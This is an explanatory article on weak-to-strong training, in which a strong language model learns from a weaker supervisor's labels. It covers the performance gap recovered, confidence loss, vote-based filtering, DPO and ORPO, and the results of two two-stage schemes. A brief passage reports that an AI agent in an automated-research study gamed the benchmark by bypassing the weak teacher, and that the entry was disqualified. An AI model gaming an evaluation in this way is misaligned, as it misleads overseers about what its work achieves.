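# Strong models that filter and refine their own training data after weak supervision

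## Background: learning from a weaker teacher and from one's own answers

Weak-to-strong training uses a less capable language model, the weak supervisor, to train a more capable one, the strong model. The weak supervisor answers a set of questions, and the strong model trains on those answers, including the wrong ones. In some schemes, the strong model then selects the answers it is most confident in, usually those that its own repeated attempts agree on, and trains on them. Nobody gives it the correct answers at any stage. This training may correct the weak supervisor's errors or reinforce the strong model's own, and research on these schemes is largely about when each happens.

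### Supervising a more capable model

Developers steer today's models largely through human judgement. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, and training makes the highly rated behaviour more frequent. The method depends on raters who can tell good work from bad. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), a study from OpenAI, examines the case where they cannot. It gives the example of an assistant that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. No reviewer could tell whether the code was safe to run or did what the user had asked for. The people overseeing such a system would be weak supervisors of a stronger model.

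Nobody had a superhuman system to experiment on, so Burns and colleagues used a small model in place of the human and a large one in place of the superhuman system. They had reason to expect that this could work, because a large model learns a great deal during pre-training, its initial training on a huge body of text, and the supervisor may only need to elicit an ability that is already there. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has since identified pre-training as essential for a strong model to surpass its weak supervisor. But the training signal rewards the strong model for reproducing its supervisor's answers, including the wrong ones.

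The experiment starts from a dataset with known correct answers, called gold answers, which the researchers split in half. They fine-tune (further train) a small model on the first half to make the weak supervisor. The weak supervisor labels the second half, and the strong model trains on those labels without access to the gold answers. For comparison, another copy of the strong model trains on the gold answers to the same questions. Its accuracy is the strong ceiling, an estimate of what the strong model could do with proper supervision. The simplest way to use the weak labels, and the usual baseline, is to train on all of them without filtering. Yang, Ma and Liu (2024) call this full weak fine-tuning in *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning*.

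To score a method, Burns and colleagues defined the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{accuracy after weak supervision} - \text{weak accuracy}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak accuracy}}$$

Suppose the weak supervisor answers 40% of test questions correctly, the strong ceiling is 80%, and the strong model reaches 70% after training on weak labels. The strong model has recovered 30 of the 40 points between its supervisor and the ceiling, so the PGR is 0.75. A PGR of 0 means the strong model did no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it did as well as it would have if trained on gold answers.

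With models from the GPT-4 family, full weak fine-tuning nearly always produced a strong model that beat its supervisor, but the size of the improvement depended on the task. On 22 language classification datasets, the performance gap recovered (PGR) was above 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often above 50% for the largest strong models. On chess puzzles, the PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors. In reward modelling, where a model predicts which of two chatbot replies a person would prefer, the PGR was usually about 10%.

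Part of the shortfall came from the strong model imitating its supervisor's errors. When the gap between the two models was large, the strong model's true accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data, as it began to fit those errors. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have added about 15 percentage points of PGR, but finding that moment requires gold answers, which are unavailable in this setting. Larger strong models copied their supervisors' mistakes less often than smaller ones did.

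Burns and colleagues also noted that using a small model as a stand-in for human supervisors may make the problem look easier than it will be. Future models will probably have a detailed representation of how people behave, so they may imitate human mistakes more easily than today's models imitate those of a small model. Today's models were also pre-trained on plenty of human-level work, which may make human-level skill easier to draw out of them than superhuman skill will be.

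### The confidence loss

Against imitation, Burns and colleagues tried an auxiliary confidence loss, which lets the strong model hold to its own prediction when the weak label contradicts it. A loss is the quantity that training makes smaller. For a yes-or-no question $x$, theirs is

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}\big(f(x), f_w(x)\big) + \alpha\,\text{CE}\big(f(x), \hat f_t(x)\big)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the probability that the strong model gives to "yes", and $f_w(x)$ is the weak supervisor's probability for the same answer. CE is the cross-entropy, which measures how badly a prediction fits its target. The term $\hat f_t(x)$ is the strong model's own prediction, rounded to 1 (yes) if $f(x)$ exceeds a threshold $t$ and to 0 (no) otherwise. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much this rounded prediction counts. It rose from 0 to its full value over the first fifth of training, which was 0.75 for the largest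 strong models and 0.5 for the rest.

The two terms combine into a single target, a weighted average of the weak label and the rounded self-prediction. If the weak supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.2 and the strong model gives it 0.9, the rounded prediction is 1, and with $\alpha$ at 0.75 the target becomes 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.8. The weak label alone would have pushed the strong model toward "no". With the smallest supervisor and the largest strong model, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. For smaller strong models, the confidence loss did slightly worse than full weak fine-tuning.

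The confidence loss relies on a short, fixed list of classes. With a constant threshold, a model could satisfy the second term perfectly by answering "yes" to everything, so Burns and colleagues reset $t$ for each batch to make exactly half the examples count as "yes". This matched their balanced datasets, but they considered it practical only when there are few classes. A mathematics problem has countless correct written solutions that differ in wording, each with a tiny probability, and nobody knows in advance what share of the questions should have each answer. Yang and colleagues, who wanted to train on such solutions, concluded that the confidence loss does not naturally extend to them.

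Progress is still easier on classification. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), two people spent seven days tuning earlier methods on a pair of small open models and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, working in parallel, reached 0.97 in five more days. When Anthropic tried one of the agents' best methods in its production training of Claude Sonnet 4, the gain was not statistically significant. The full write-up, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reports that all three test beds were two-way classifications, so the study leaves open whether the methods would work as well on free-form solutions.

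### School mathematics as a test bed

Work on free-form solutions has relied heavily on mathematics, because a model can word its reasoning in any way while a program checks its final answer against the correct one. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school word problems. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021) introduced MATH, which has 12,500 high-school competition problems graded from 1 to 5 by difficulty. In one GSM8K question, shown in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a girl sells 48 clips in April and half as many in May. The solution calculates 24 for May, adds the 48 from April, and gives 72 as the final answer.

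GSM8K and MATH are now too easy for frontier models. GPT-4 already scored 92% on GSM8K, according to the HLF Foundation's *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks*. Vals AI no longer adds new models to the leaderboard on its *MATH 500* page, which covers a common test version of MATH; the top score in January 2026 was 96.4%. By that autumn, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement had reported a score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of far harder problems.

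GSM8K and MATH now serve as controlled test beds because they have gold answers, marking is automatic, and researchers can pick older or smaller models that still leave a gap to recover. That gap can be so narrow that small changes in accuracy move the PGR a lot. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) used a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters to supervise one with 70 billion on GSM8K. A rise in accuracy from 75.2% to 81.5% took the PGR from 7% to 120%. Those figures imply a gap of only about 5.6 points between the weak accuracy and the strong ceiling, so each point of accuracy corresponded to about 18 points of PGR. A PGR can pass 100% because the strong ceiling comes from training on one particular set of gold solutions, and a model can do better than that.

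### Sampling, voting and self-training

When a task has no fixed list of classes, researchers have to infer a model's confidence from repeated attempts. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each from a probability distribution over possible next tokens. Greedy decoding always chooses the most likely token. Sampling chooses at random according to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how much the choices vary. At any temperature above zero, ten attempts at one question can produce ten different solutions.

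A majority vote takes the final answer that occurs most often among them. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), the original paper on this kind of voting, drew 40 solutions per question and compared the vote with a single greedy solution. For PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters, the vote raised accuracy on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%, a comparison that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reproduces. The vote share is the winning answer's fraction of all the samples:

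$$\text{vote share} = \frac{\text{samples that end in the most frequent answer}}{\text{all samples}}$$

In an example from Yang and colleagues, 8 of 10 sampled solutions reach 4.2, so the model's answer is 4.2, with a vote share of 0.8. Shi and colleagues also measure vote share over ten samples.

A vote can be right even when most of the samples are wrong. Suppose a model answers 72, the correct answer to the question about the clips, in only three of ten attempts. If no wrong answer occurs more than twice among the other seven, 72 still wins with a vote share of 0.3. But if six of the ten attempts forget to add the April sales, 24 wins with a share of 0.6. Someone who saw only the vote shares would trust this wrong answer more than the right answer in the first case. Drawing more samples doesn't fix this, because it only makes the model's most likely answer more certain to win.

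One of the agents in Anthropic's study found that the most common answer to each mathematics problem was usually correct, so it skipped the weak teacher and had the strong model choose that answer every time. Anthropic disqualified the entry as an attempt to game the test. A good PGR on mathematics may therefore depend very little on the weak supervisor.

An answer that wins a vote can become a training label, which is treated as correct because the model favours it, although nobody has checked it. Training a model on labels it produced itself is called self-training, an older idea from classification. *Self-Training* (Amini, Feofanov and colleagues, 2022) surveys a form in which a classifier learns from a small labelled set, labels further examples itself, keeps those on which its margin exceeds a threshold, and trains again on the enlarged set. If the first model generalizes poorly, its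 errors can spread through the later rounds, a problem that *Approximately Bayes-Optimal Pseudo Label Selection* (2023) discusses as confirmation bias.

Burns and colleagues noted that their confidence loss resembles self-training. It uses the strong model's own rounded prediction as a label, but also trains the model towards the weak label, even when the two disagree. Yang and colleagues' procedure for free-form solutions separates these influences into two stages. It first fine-tunes the strong model on a filtered set of answers, then trains it on its own judgements.

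### Training on single solutions and on pairs

Supervised fine-tuning shows the model a question with one solution and raises the probability of each token in that solution. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the solution's probability and has no term that penalizes other solutions, so their probability can rise too. In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) fine-tuned OPT-350M, a small language model, only on the preferred replies from a dataset of comparisons, and the rejected replies also became more probable.

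Preference optimization addresses this with contrastive pairs: two solutions to one question, one of them marked as preferred and the other as rejected. The usual method is direct preference optimization (DPO), from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Standard RLHF first trains a separate reward model on human comparisons, and then uses reinforcement learning to raise the reward while a penalty keeps the language model close to where it started. Rafailov and colleagues showed that the best model under that penalty determines the reward, up to a term that is the same for every solution to a given question. That term cancels when one compares two solutions, which leaves a loss in the language model's own probabilities:

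$$\text{DPO loss for one pair} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_w) - g(y_l)\,]\big), \qquad g(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Training minimizes the average of this loss over all pairs in the dataset. In each pair, $x$ is the question, $y_w$ is the preferred solution (for "win") and $y_l$ is the rejected one (for "lose"). The model being trained has weights $\theta$ and gives solution $y$ the probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before this stage, normally the model produced by supervised fine-tuning, and $\beta$ controls how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

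The gain $g(y)$ measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much more likely a solution has become since the stage began. Both gains start at 0, where the loss is log 2 (about 0.69). The loss falls as the preferred solution's gain rises relative to the rejected one's, and the pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order affect the weight updates most. Since the loss depends only on the difference between the gains, it can also fall while both solutions become less probable, if the rejected one's probability falls by a larger factor.

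ORPO, short for odds ratio preference optimization, has no reference model and keeps a fine-tuning term in the loss. For one pair, Hong and colleagues' loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} - \lambda \log \sigma\!\left(\log \frac{\text{odds}_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\text{odds}_\theta(y_l \mid x)}\right), \qquad \text{odds}_\theta(y \mid x) = \frac{P_\theta(y \mid x)}{1-P_\theta(y \mid x)}$$

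$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$ is the supervised fine-tuning loss on the preferred solution. $P_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the current model assigns to the solution's tokens, so long solutions are not penalized for their length. Values of 0.8 and 0.5 give odds of 4 and 1, so the odds ratio between two such solutions is 4. The weight $\lambda$ is small, between 0.1 and 0.25 in Hong and colleagues' runs with the larger models. The fine-tuning term keeps pushing the preferred solution's probability up, which DPO does not guarantee, and it means ORPO does not need a separate round of fine-tuning beforehand.

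Both losses take as given which solution in a pair is marked as better. Rafailov and colleagues had human judges in mind, but the losses work the same way when the marks come from a vote among the model's own answers. If 24 wins the vote on the clip question, the loss trains the model to prefer a solution ending in 24 to one ending in 72, the correct answer.

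## How the two-stage schemes work, step by step

Yang et al. and Shi et al. both fine-tune the strong model on a filtered subset of the weak supervisor's answers, then use the improved model to get more training data from the same questions. They differ in which model does the filtering and what happens to the rejected answers. These differences affect which errors can get into the training data.

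### Keeping the answers on which two models agree

Yang and colleagues split the training data as Burns and colleagues had done, using one half to make the weak supervisor and the other to train the strong model. For GSM8K, they added similar problems to each half until it held 7,000 questions. For MATH, each half held 6,000. In separate runs, they used three small models, Llama2-7b, Gemma-2b and Mistral-7b, as the weak supervisor. The strong model was Llama2-70b.

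The weak supervisor first writes a solution to every question in the strong model's half. The strong model then solves the same questions by in-context learning, with worked examples in its prompt and no change to its weights. The examples are four of the weak supervisor's solutions, picked at random, and nobody checks them. If the weak supervisor is right 60% of the time, all four examples will be right only about 13% of the time. Even so, Llama2-70b did far better with these examples than with none.

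Every question now has two solutions, one from each model. The agreement filter, which Yang and colleagues call final answer consistency, keeps a question only if both solutions end in the same answer. The steps and the wording can differ. An open-ended problem has many possible wrong answers, so two models that make unrelated mistakes will rarely reach the same one.

Some invented numbers show how much this can help. Suppose the weak supervisor answers 40% of the questions correctly and the strong model 60%, independently of each other. Both are right on 24% of the questions and both are wrong on another 24%. If they give the same wrong answer on a tenth of the questions they both get wrong, the filter keeps 24% of the questions with a right answer and 2.4% with a wrong one, so about 91% of the surviving answers are correct. If they give the same wrong answer on half of those questions,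 the filter keeps 12% with a wrong answer, and only 67% of the surviving answers are correct. The strong model has just read four of the weak supervisor's solutions, which may make their mistakes more alike.

Yang and colleagues then fine-tune three copies of the strong model on the questions that passed. One copy trains on the weak supervisor's solutions, one on the strong model's own, and one on both, so it sees two solutions to each question. They use LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, is 1 × 10⁻⁴, and the batch size is 8. They make two passes through the data on GSM8K and three on MATH.

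The whole step can be repeated. In the second round, the copy trained on weak solutions replaces the weak supervisor, and the copy trained on the strong model's own solutions replaces the strong model. Both generate new solutions to all the questions, this time without examples in the prompt. The filter compares their answers, and the three new fine-tuning runs start from the original Llama2-70b.

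A question that failed the filter in the first round can therefore enter the training set in the second. But a wrong answer that passed is likely to pass again, because both copies have since trained on it. Restarting from the original weights does not remove the error from the labels. Yang and colleagues argue that the two copies differ enough for their agreement to be informative, because they learned from different sources. Both are still copies of one model, so their mistakes are probably more alike than those of Gemma-2b and Llama2-70b. Yang and colleagues ran two rounds on GSM8K but only one on MATH, where the filtered labels were less accurate. They warn that another round can do harm if the data are poor or the model overfits.

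On MATH, Yang and colleagues also had to relax the filter. The two models agreed on only 448 of the 6,000 questions when Gemma-2b was the supervisor and 584 when Mistral-7b was, too few to train on. So the researchers added randomly chosen questions on which the models disagreed, until they had 1,000 questions for Gemma-2b and 2,000 for Mistral-7b. As a result, most of the training questions in both runs had failed the filter, and at least one of the two solutions to each of these must be wrong.

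### Building pairs from a vote

Stage two uses the combined model from the last round. Yang and colleagues chose it because its solutions are more varied, which gives stage two more to contrast. When they sampled ten solutions to each GSM8K question, the copy trained only on the strong model's own solutions gave nearly the same solution every time on more than 36% of the questions.

The combined model samples ten solutions to every question at a temperature of 1.0, including the questions that failed the agreement filter. If the most frequent final answer has a vote share below 0.6, the question is dropped. Otherwise that answer becomes a self-made label. In the earlier clip question, this threshold would exclude the right answer, which won with a vote share of 0.3, and admit the wrong one, which won with 0.6.

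Each question that passes can supply one contrastive pair, and the weak supervisor's original solution is always half of it:

- If the weak solution ends in the majority answer, it becomes the preferred solution. The rejected one is a random choice from the strong model's samples that end in some other answer.
- If the weak solution ends in a different answer, it becomes the rejected solution. The preferred one is a random choice from the samples that end in the majority answer.

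When all ten samples agree with the weak supervisor, there is nothing to reject and the rule gives no pair.

The weak solution in Yang and colleagues' pair adds mistakes that the strong model might not have produced in ten attempts. If both halves came from the strong model's own samples, the pair would only contrast an answer the model gives often with one it gives rarely, and the model already ranks them in that order.

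Training continues from the combined model's weights and makes a single pass through the pairs. Yang and colleagues tried DPO with a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵ and ORPO with a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵. For ORPO, they used a weight of 0.1, 0.5 or 1.0 on the term that compares the two solutions.

### A right majority and a wrong one

In one problem from Yang and colleagues' paper, Bob has 10 roommates and John has five more than twice as many. The weak supervisor ignores the word "twice", adds 10 and 5, and answers 15. The strong model's majority answer is 25. Some of its samples double 10 and add 5, while others let *x* be the number of Bob's roommates and compute 2*x* + 5.

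Since 15 is not the majority answer, the weak solution becomes the rejected half of the pair, and one of the solutions ending in 25 becomes the preferred half. The two differ exactly where the weak supervisor went wrong. Training makes the solution that doubles Bob's number more probable relative to the one that does not. The model therefore learns the correct step, although nobody has told it that the answer is 25.

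In an invented case, the weak supervisor reads the problem correctly and answers 25. The strong model usually misreads it, adding 5 to Bob's 10 before doubling, and gets 30. Seven of its ten samples end in 30, two in 25 and one in 15. The vote share is 0.7, so the question passes. The weak answer differs from the majority answer, so the correct weak solution becomes the rejected half of the pair, and one of the seven wrong solutions becomes the preferred half. The pair uses neither of the strong model's two correct samples.

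The gradient of the DPO loss shows what this pair does to the model. In the notation used earlier, where $g(y)$ is the gain of a solution since the start of the stage, Rafailov and colleagues derived for one pair

$$\nabla_\theta L = -\beta\, w\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big], \qquad w = \sigma\big(\beta\,[g(y_l) - g(y_w)]\big)$$

Training moves the weights against this gradient, which pushes the probability of the preferred solution $y_w$ up and that of the rejected solution $y_l$ down. In the invented case, $y_w$ ends in 30 and $y_l$ ends in 25, so the update favours the misreading.

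The factor $w$ sets how strongly the pair affects training. It starts at 0.5, when both gains are zero. Suppose other pairs teach the model to read such problems properly, so that the correct solution gains on the wrong one and $\beta\,[g(y_l) - g(y_w)]$ reaches 1. Then $w$ rises to 0.73, and the mislabelled pair pushes the model harder towards 30. If the model instead learns the wrong label and the same quantity falls to −1, $w$ drops to 0.27. This weighting is useful only if the labels are right. With ORPO, the fine-tuning term also trains the model directly on the solution that ends in 30, as if it were a gold solution.

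The two models can be right or wrong in five combinations. The correct answer in each row is 25:

| Weak answer | Majority answer | Preferred solution ends in | Rejected solution ends in | Effect of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 25 | 25 | 15 | Favours the right answer |
| 25 | 25 | 25 (weak solution) | Any other answer | Favours the right answer |
| 25 | 30 | 30 | 25 | Favours a wrong answer over the right one |
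| 15 | 30 | 30 | 15 | Favours one wrong answer over another |
| 30 | 30 | 30 (weak solution) | Any other answer, possibly 25 | Favours a wrong answer |

The pair always favours the majority answer, and the weak supervisor's answer determines only the rejected one. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* justifies voting on the grounds that faulty solutions are less likely than correct ones to agree on an answer. This holds for arithmetic slips, which can lead to many different answers, but not for a misreading that the model makes in most of its attempts.

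### Relabelling the discarded questions

Shi and colleagues reused the training questions from Yang and colleagues. Rather than train their own weak supervisors, they used small models that the models' developers had already tuned to follow instructions. Llama 3 8B Instruct supervised Llama 3 70B, and Deepseek 7B Chat supervised Deepseek 67B Base. Their scheme uses neither an agreement filter nor contrastive pairs.

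In this scheme, the weak supervisor does the first round of filtering by voting. It samples ten step-by-step solutions to each question at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.9, which limits each choice to the most likely tokens that together hold 90% of the probability. The most frequent final answer becomes the label, and the question goes into training set A if that answer's vote share reaches a threshold. All other questions go into a discard pile. Shi and colleagues define the filter by final answers alone, so anyone rebuilding the scheme has to decide which of the agreeing solutions to train on.

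The strong model trains on set A, then answers the questions in the discard pile. Many of these are hard or on less common topics, and leaving them out would make the training set easier than the test. The fine-tuned model sees only the question and a cue to answer, with no worked examples. It produces several solutions to each question, and a second vote-share filter, with its own threshold, keeps the answers that the model gives consistently. Shi and colleagues also throw out solutions that reach no valid answer or skip the step-by-step reasoning. The remaining solutions form training set B.

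They then return to the original strong model and fine-tune it on sets A and B together. The intermediate model contributes answers to set B, but none of its weights carry over. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (2025) also describes retraining from scratch, after replacing doubtful solutions in the training set. Shi and colleagues update all of the model's weights, whereas Yang and colleagues used LoRA. For both GSM8K and MATH, Shi and colleagues make two passes through the data with a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵ and a batch size of 128.

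In an additional experiment with the Deepseek models, Shi and colleagues made another pass through the leftover questions, using the model from the end of stage two to answer them. They added its consistent answers to the training data. They also adapted the scheme to classification, where there are no written solutions to vote on, by filtering on the score that the model gives to its chosen class.

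The thresholds need more care than in Yang and colleagues' scheme, which used 0.6 throughout. Shi and colleagues tried stage-one thresholds from 30% upwards in steps of ten points, combined the more promising ones with several stage-two thresholds, and trained a separate model for each combination. The best combination was different every time:

| Strong model and dataset | Stage-one threshold | Stage-two threshold |
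|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, GSM8K | 60% | 60% |
| Llama 3 70B, MATH | 70% | 80% |
| Deepseek 67B, GSM8K | 70% | 70% |
| Deepseek 67B, MATH | 30% | 40% |

A threshold of 30% admits an answer that only three samples in ten share. These combinations are the best because the models trained with them scored highest on test questions with gold answers. So although the strong model never trains on gold answers, the choice of its training data depended on some. A developer without gold answers could not choose the combinations this way, and Shi and colleagues leave automatic threshold selection to future work.

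### Where each scheme lets errors in

The roommates problem shows how differently the two schemes can treat the same mistake. Suppose both stages of Shi and colleagues' scheme use a threshold of 60%, and the weak supervisor answers 15 in four of ten samples, 25 in three and something else in the rest. The most common answer has only 40% of the votes, so the scheme discards the question. If the fine-tuned strong model then answers 25 in eight of ten samples, the question returns to the training set with the correct label.

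But if the weak supervisor overlooks "twice" in seven of its ten samples, the answer 15 goes into set A. The strong model never votes on it, because stage two covers only discarded questions. In Yang and colleagues' scheme, a strong model that reliably answers 25 would have made this weak solution the rejected half of a pair.

Shi and colleagues' method does better in the opposite case, where the weak supervisor consistently gives the correct answer, 25, and the strong model tends towards 30. The correct answer stays in set A, whereas Yang and colleagues' rule would train the strong model against it. The strong model's mistake gets into Shi and colleagues' data only when the weak supervisor is too inconsistent to pass the first filter. Even then, supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of a solution ending in 30 without specifically lowering the probability of a correct one.

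Which scheme does less damage therefore depends on whether the weak supervisor or the strong model makes confident mistakes more often. The table lists the design choices behind this.

| | Yang and colleagues | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects in stage one | The weak supervisor and the strong model together | The weak supervisor alone |
| Signal in stage one | Both models reach the same final answer | The weak supervisor's vote share over ten samples |
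| Who selects in stage two | The combined model, on all questions | The fine-tuned strong model, on discarded questions only |
| Signal in stage two | Vote share of at least 0.6 over ten samples | Vote share above a threshold that varies by model and dataset |
| Questions that fail the first filter | Return for the next round and for stage two | Return with the strong model's answer if its vote share is high enough |
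| Weak solutions that the strong model contradicts | Become the rejected half of a pair if the vote passes the threshold | Stay in set A if the weak supervisor was consistent; otherwise drop out |
| Training in stage two | Preference optimization on pairs | Supervised fine-tuning on single solutions |
| Starting point for stage two | Continues from the combined model | Restarts from the original strong model |

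## Accuracy gains reported for complete schemes

Yang et al. and Shi et al. both report that their complete schemes do much better than full weak fine-tuning. They compare a strong model's test accuracy after the whole procedure with its accuracy after simpler treatment. The measured gain depends on the baseline, and some of the largest gains shrink when the baseline is a good prompt.

### Llama2-70b on GSM8K

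Yang and colleagues tested their scheme on the 1,319 GSM8K test questions, with Llama2-70b as the strong model. The table gives accuracy in percent:

| Weak supervisor | Weak accuracy | Full weak fine-tuning | After stage one | After stage two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2b | 25.17 | 29.04 | 56.03 | 64.52 |
| Llama2-7b | 33.81 | 42.38 | 62.62 | 68.16 |
| Mistral-7b | 59.51 | 61.33 | 68.39 | 72.18 |

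The stage-one scores are for the combined model, which was trained on both models' solutions. The stage-two score for each supervisor is the better of the DPO and ORPO results. Yang and colleagues' PGR figures imply that the strong model would score about 72% if trained on gold solutions. The complete scheme matched that ceiling with Mistral-7b as the supervisor and recovered about 84% of the gap with Gemma-2b.

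The most striking gain came with Gemma-2b as the weak model, where stage one beat full weak fine-tuning by 27 points. But Llama2-70b had already scored 56.48% before any training, with four of Gemma-2b's solutions in its prompt. After stage one, the combined model answered about six fewer questions correctly than the prompted model, though the copy trained only on the strong model's own solutions did better, at 60.12%. Stage two added 8.5 points to the combined model's score, which put the complete scheme 8 points, or 106 questions, ahead of prompting. That lead is far larger than chance would explain, but it is less than a quarter of the scheme's 35-point lead over full weak fine-tuning.

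With more carefully chosen examples in the prompt, again from Gemma-2b, Llama2-70b reached 64.06% without fine-tuning, about six questions short of the complete scheme. Fine-tuning it on those of its answers that passed the agreement filter raised the score only to 64.75%. Yang and colleagues note that choosing good examples is difficult in this setting and leave the problem open. They report no stage-two run from this stronger starting point, so it is unclear how much the contrastive pairs would have added.

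Llama2-70b already had much of the ability. With no examples it scored 12.36%, or 18.35% when the prompt told it to think step by step. With four solutions from a weaker model as examples, some of them probably wrong, it scored 56.48%.

*A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* (Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues, 2024) describes a case that suggests why flawed examples can help so much. A small model, Falcon 7B, was told to answer questions as a pirate, and it wrongly named John Wayne as the actor who played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*. GPT-3.5, given other pirate answers of this kind in its prompt, answered the same question as a pirate too, but correctly named Paul Newman. It picked up the style from the weak answers and supplied the fact itself. Worked solutions to mathematics problems may similarly show the strong model how to lay out an answer that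 it can mostly calculate for itself.

### Harder problems

Scores on MATH were much lower, and the differences between them amounted to only a few problems. The test set has 500 problems, so each is worth 0.2 points.

| Weak supervisor | Weak accuracy | Full weak fine-tuning | After stage one | After stage two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7b | 4.4 | 5.8 | 14.0 | 15.0 |
| Gemma-2b | 11.6 | 10.0 | 14.2 | 16.0 |
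| Mistral-7b | 13.6 | 14.4 | 14.8 | 17.0 |

Both baseline scores for Llama2-7b and the weak accuracy of Mistral-7b follow from the paper's PGR values, as does a strong ceiling of 17.8%. An appendix table in the paper swaps the stage-one scores for Gemma-2b and Mistral-7b, but the PGR values fit the order shown here.

With Gemma-2b as supervisor, full weak fine-tuning left Llama2-70b solving eight fewer problems than Gemma-2b itself. Under the complete scheme, Llama2-70b solved more problems than it did after full weak fine-tuning: 46 more with Llama2-7b as supervisor, 30 more with Gemma-2b and 13 more with Mistral-7b. Stage two contributed only 5, 9 and 11 of these, respectively, all with ORPO, since DPO lowered the scores. At an accuracy of about 15% on 500 problems, the standard error from the choice of problems alone is about eight problems, so none of the three stage-two gains is convincing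 by itself, although all three are positive.

Yang and colleagues also report that the final models beat the strong ceiling on the hardest problems, levels 4 and 5, and they attribute this to learning from incorrect solutions. But the same models scored below the ceiling overall, so they must have done worse than it on the easier levels.

They then tried a newer pair, with Llama 3 8B Instruct supervising Llama 3 70B. In preliminary tests on GSM8K and MATH, prompting already drew out most of what Llama 3 70B could do, and further training added little or made it worse. Yang and colleagues therefore moved to OlympicArena, a collection of olympiad-level problems from several subjects. They used 6,020 questions for training, without solutions, and 313 for testing. The scores are easier to judge as counts:

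| Model | Problems solved, of 313 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | 37 | 11.82% |
| Strong model, prompted with four weak solutions | 27 | 8.63% |
| Strong model, full weak fine-tuning | 39 | 12.46% |
| Strong model, after stage one | 37 | 11.82% |
| Strong model, after stage two | 49 | 15.65% |

The gain of 3.19 points over full weak fine-tuning amounts to ten more problems solved. With so few test questions, each of these accuracies has a standard error of about two points, so the result is encouraging but far from certain. Prompting was the worst option here, unlike on GSM8K, so no single baseline is right for every task.

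### Llama 3 and Deepseek

Shi and colleagues, whose scheme relabels the discarded questions, ran it on two pairs of models. In the table, the last column is the average over all the threshold combinations they tried in stage two:

| Strong model and test | Weak accuracy | Strong ceiling | Full weak fine-tuning | Best after stage one | Best after stage two | Average after stage two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
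| Llama 3 70B, GSM8K | 74.8 | 80.4 | 75.2 | 80.3 | 81.5 | 80.6 |
| Llama 3 70B, MATH | 23.8 | 33.2 | 27.2 | 34.4 | 35.2 | 31.9 |
| Deepseek 67B, GSM8K | 48.4 | 75.7 | 62.4 | 71.1 | 72.9 | 71.4 |
| Deepseek 67B, MATH | 11.4 | 19.6 | 16.8 | 21.2 | 21.8 | 19.7 |

Full weak fine-tuning of Llama 3 on MATH reaches 27.2%, so the final gain is 8 points. The 27.2% comes from the paper's appendix and is the only value that fits the reported PGR of 36%. The main text misprints it as 18.2%, which would make the gain 17 points.

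The best scores are also somewhat inflated, because Shi and colleagues picked them by test accuracy from 20 to 24 settings per row. On the two MATH rows, the average gain over full weak fine-tuning is only a little over half the best gain. Even so, the advantage does not depend on the choice of threshold, since 59 of the 60 stage-two runs across the four rows beat full weak fine-tuning and the other fell short by one problem.

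Shi and colleagues report no score for either strong model before training, so it is harder to tell whether the scheme beats a good prompt. Yang and colleagues' preliminary tests with Llama 3 70B suggest that prompting might have achieved part of the gain on both datasets.

Most of the improvement came by the end of stage one. Llama 3, for example, had gained 5.1 of its 6.3 points on GSM8K by then, and Deepseek had gained 4.4 of its 5 points on MATH. The rest is hard to attribute to any one change, because stage two adds more questions, harder questions and answers from a better model all at once.

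A further pass through the leftover questions helped Deepseek slightly. On GSM8K, the best of three thresholds raised accuracy from 72.9% to 73.8%, while the other two left it the same or a little lower. On MATH, Deepseek solved three more problems with the best threshold.

Gains were smaller on SciQ, a set of science questions that Shi and colleagues treated as a classification task. With a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model as the supervisor, the scheme improved on full weak fine-tuning by 0.6 points for a 7-billion-parameter student and 1.1 points for a 14-billion-parameter one. Both students stayed well below their strong ceilings.

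### PGR above 100%

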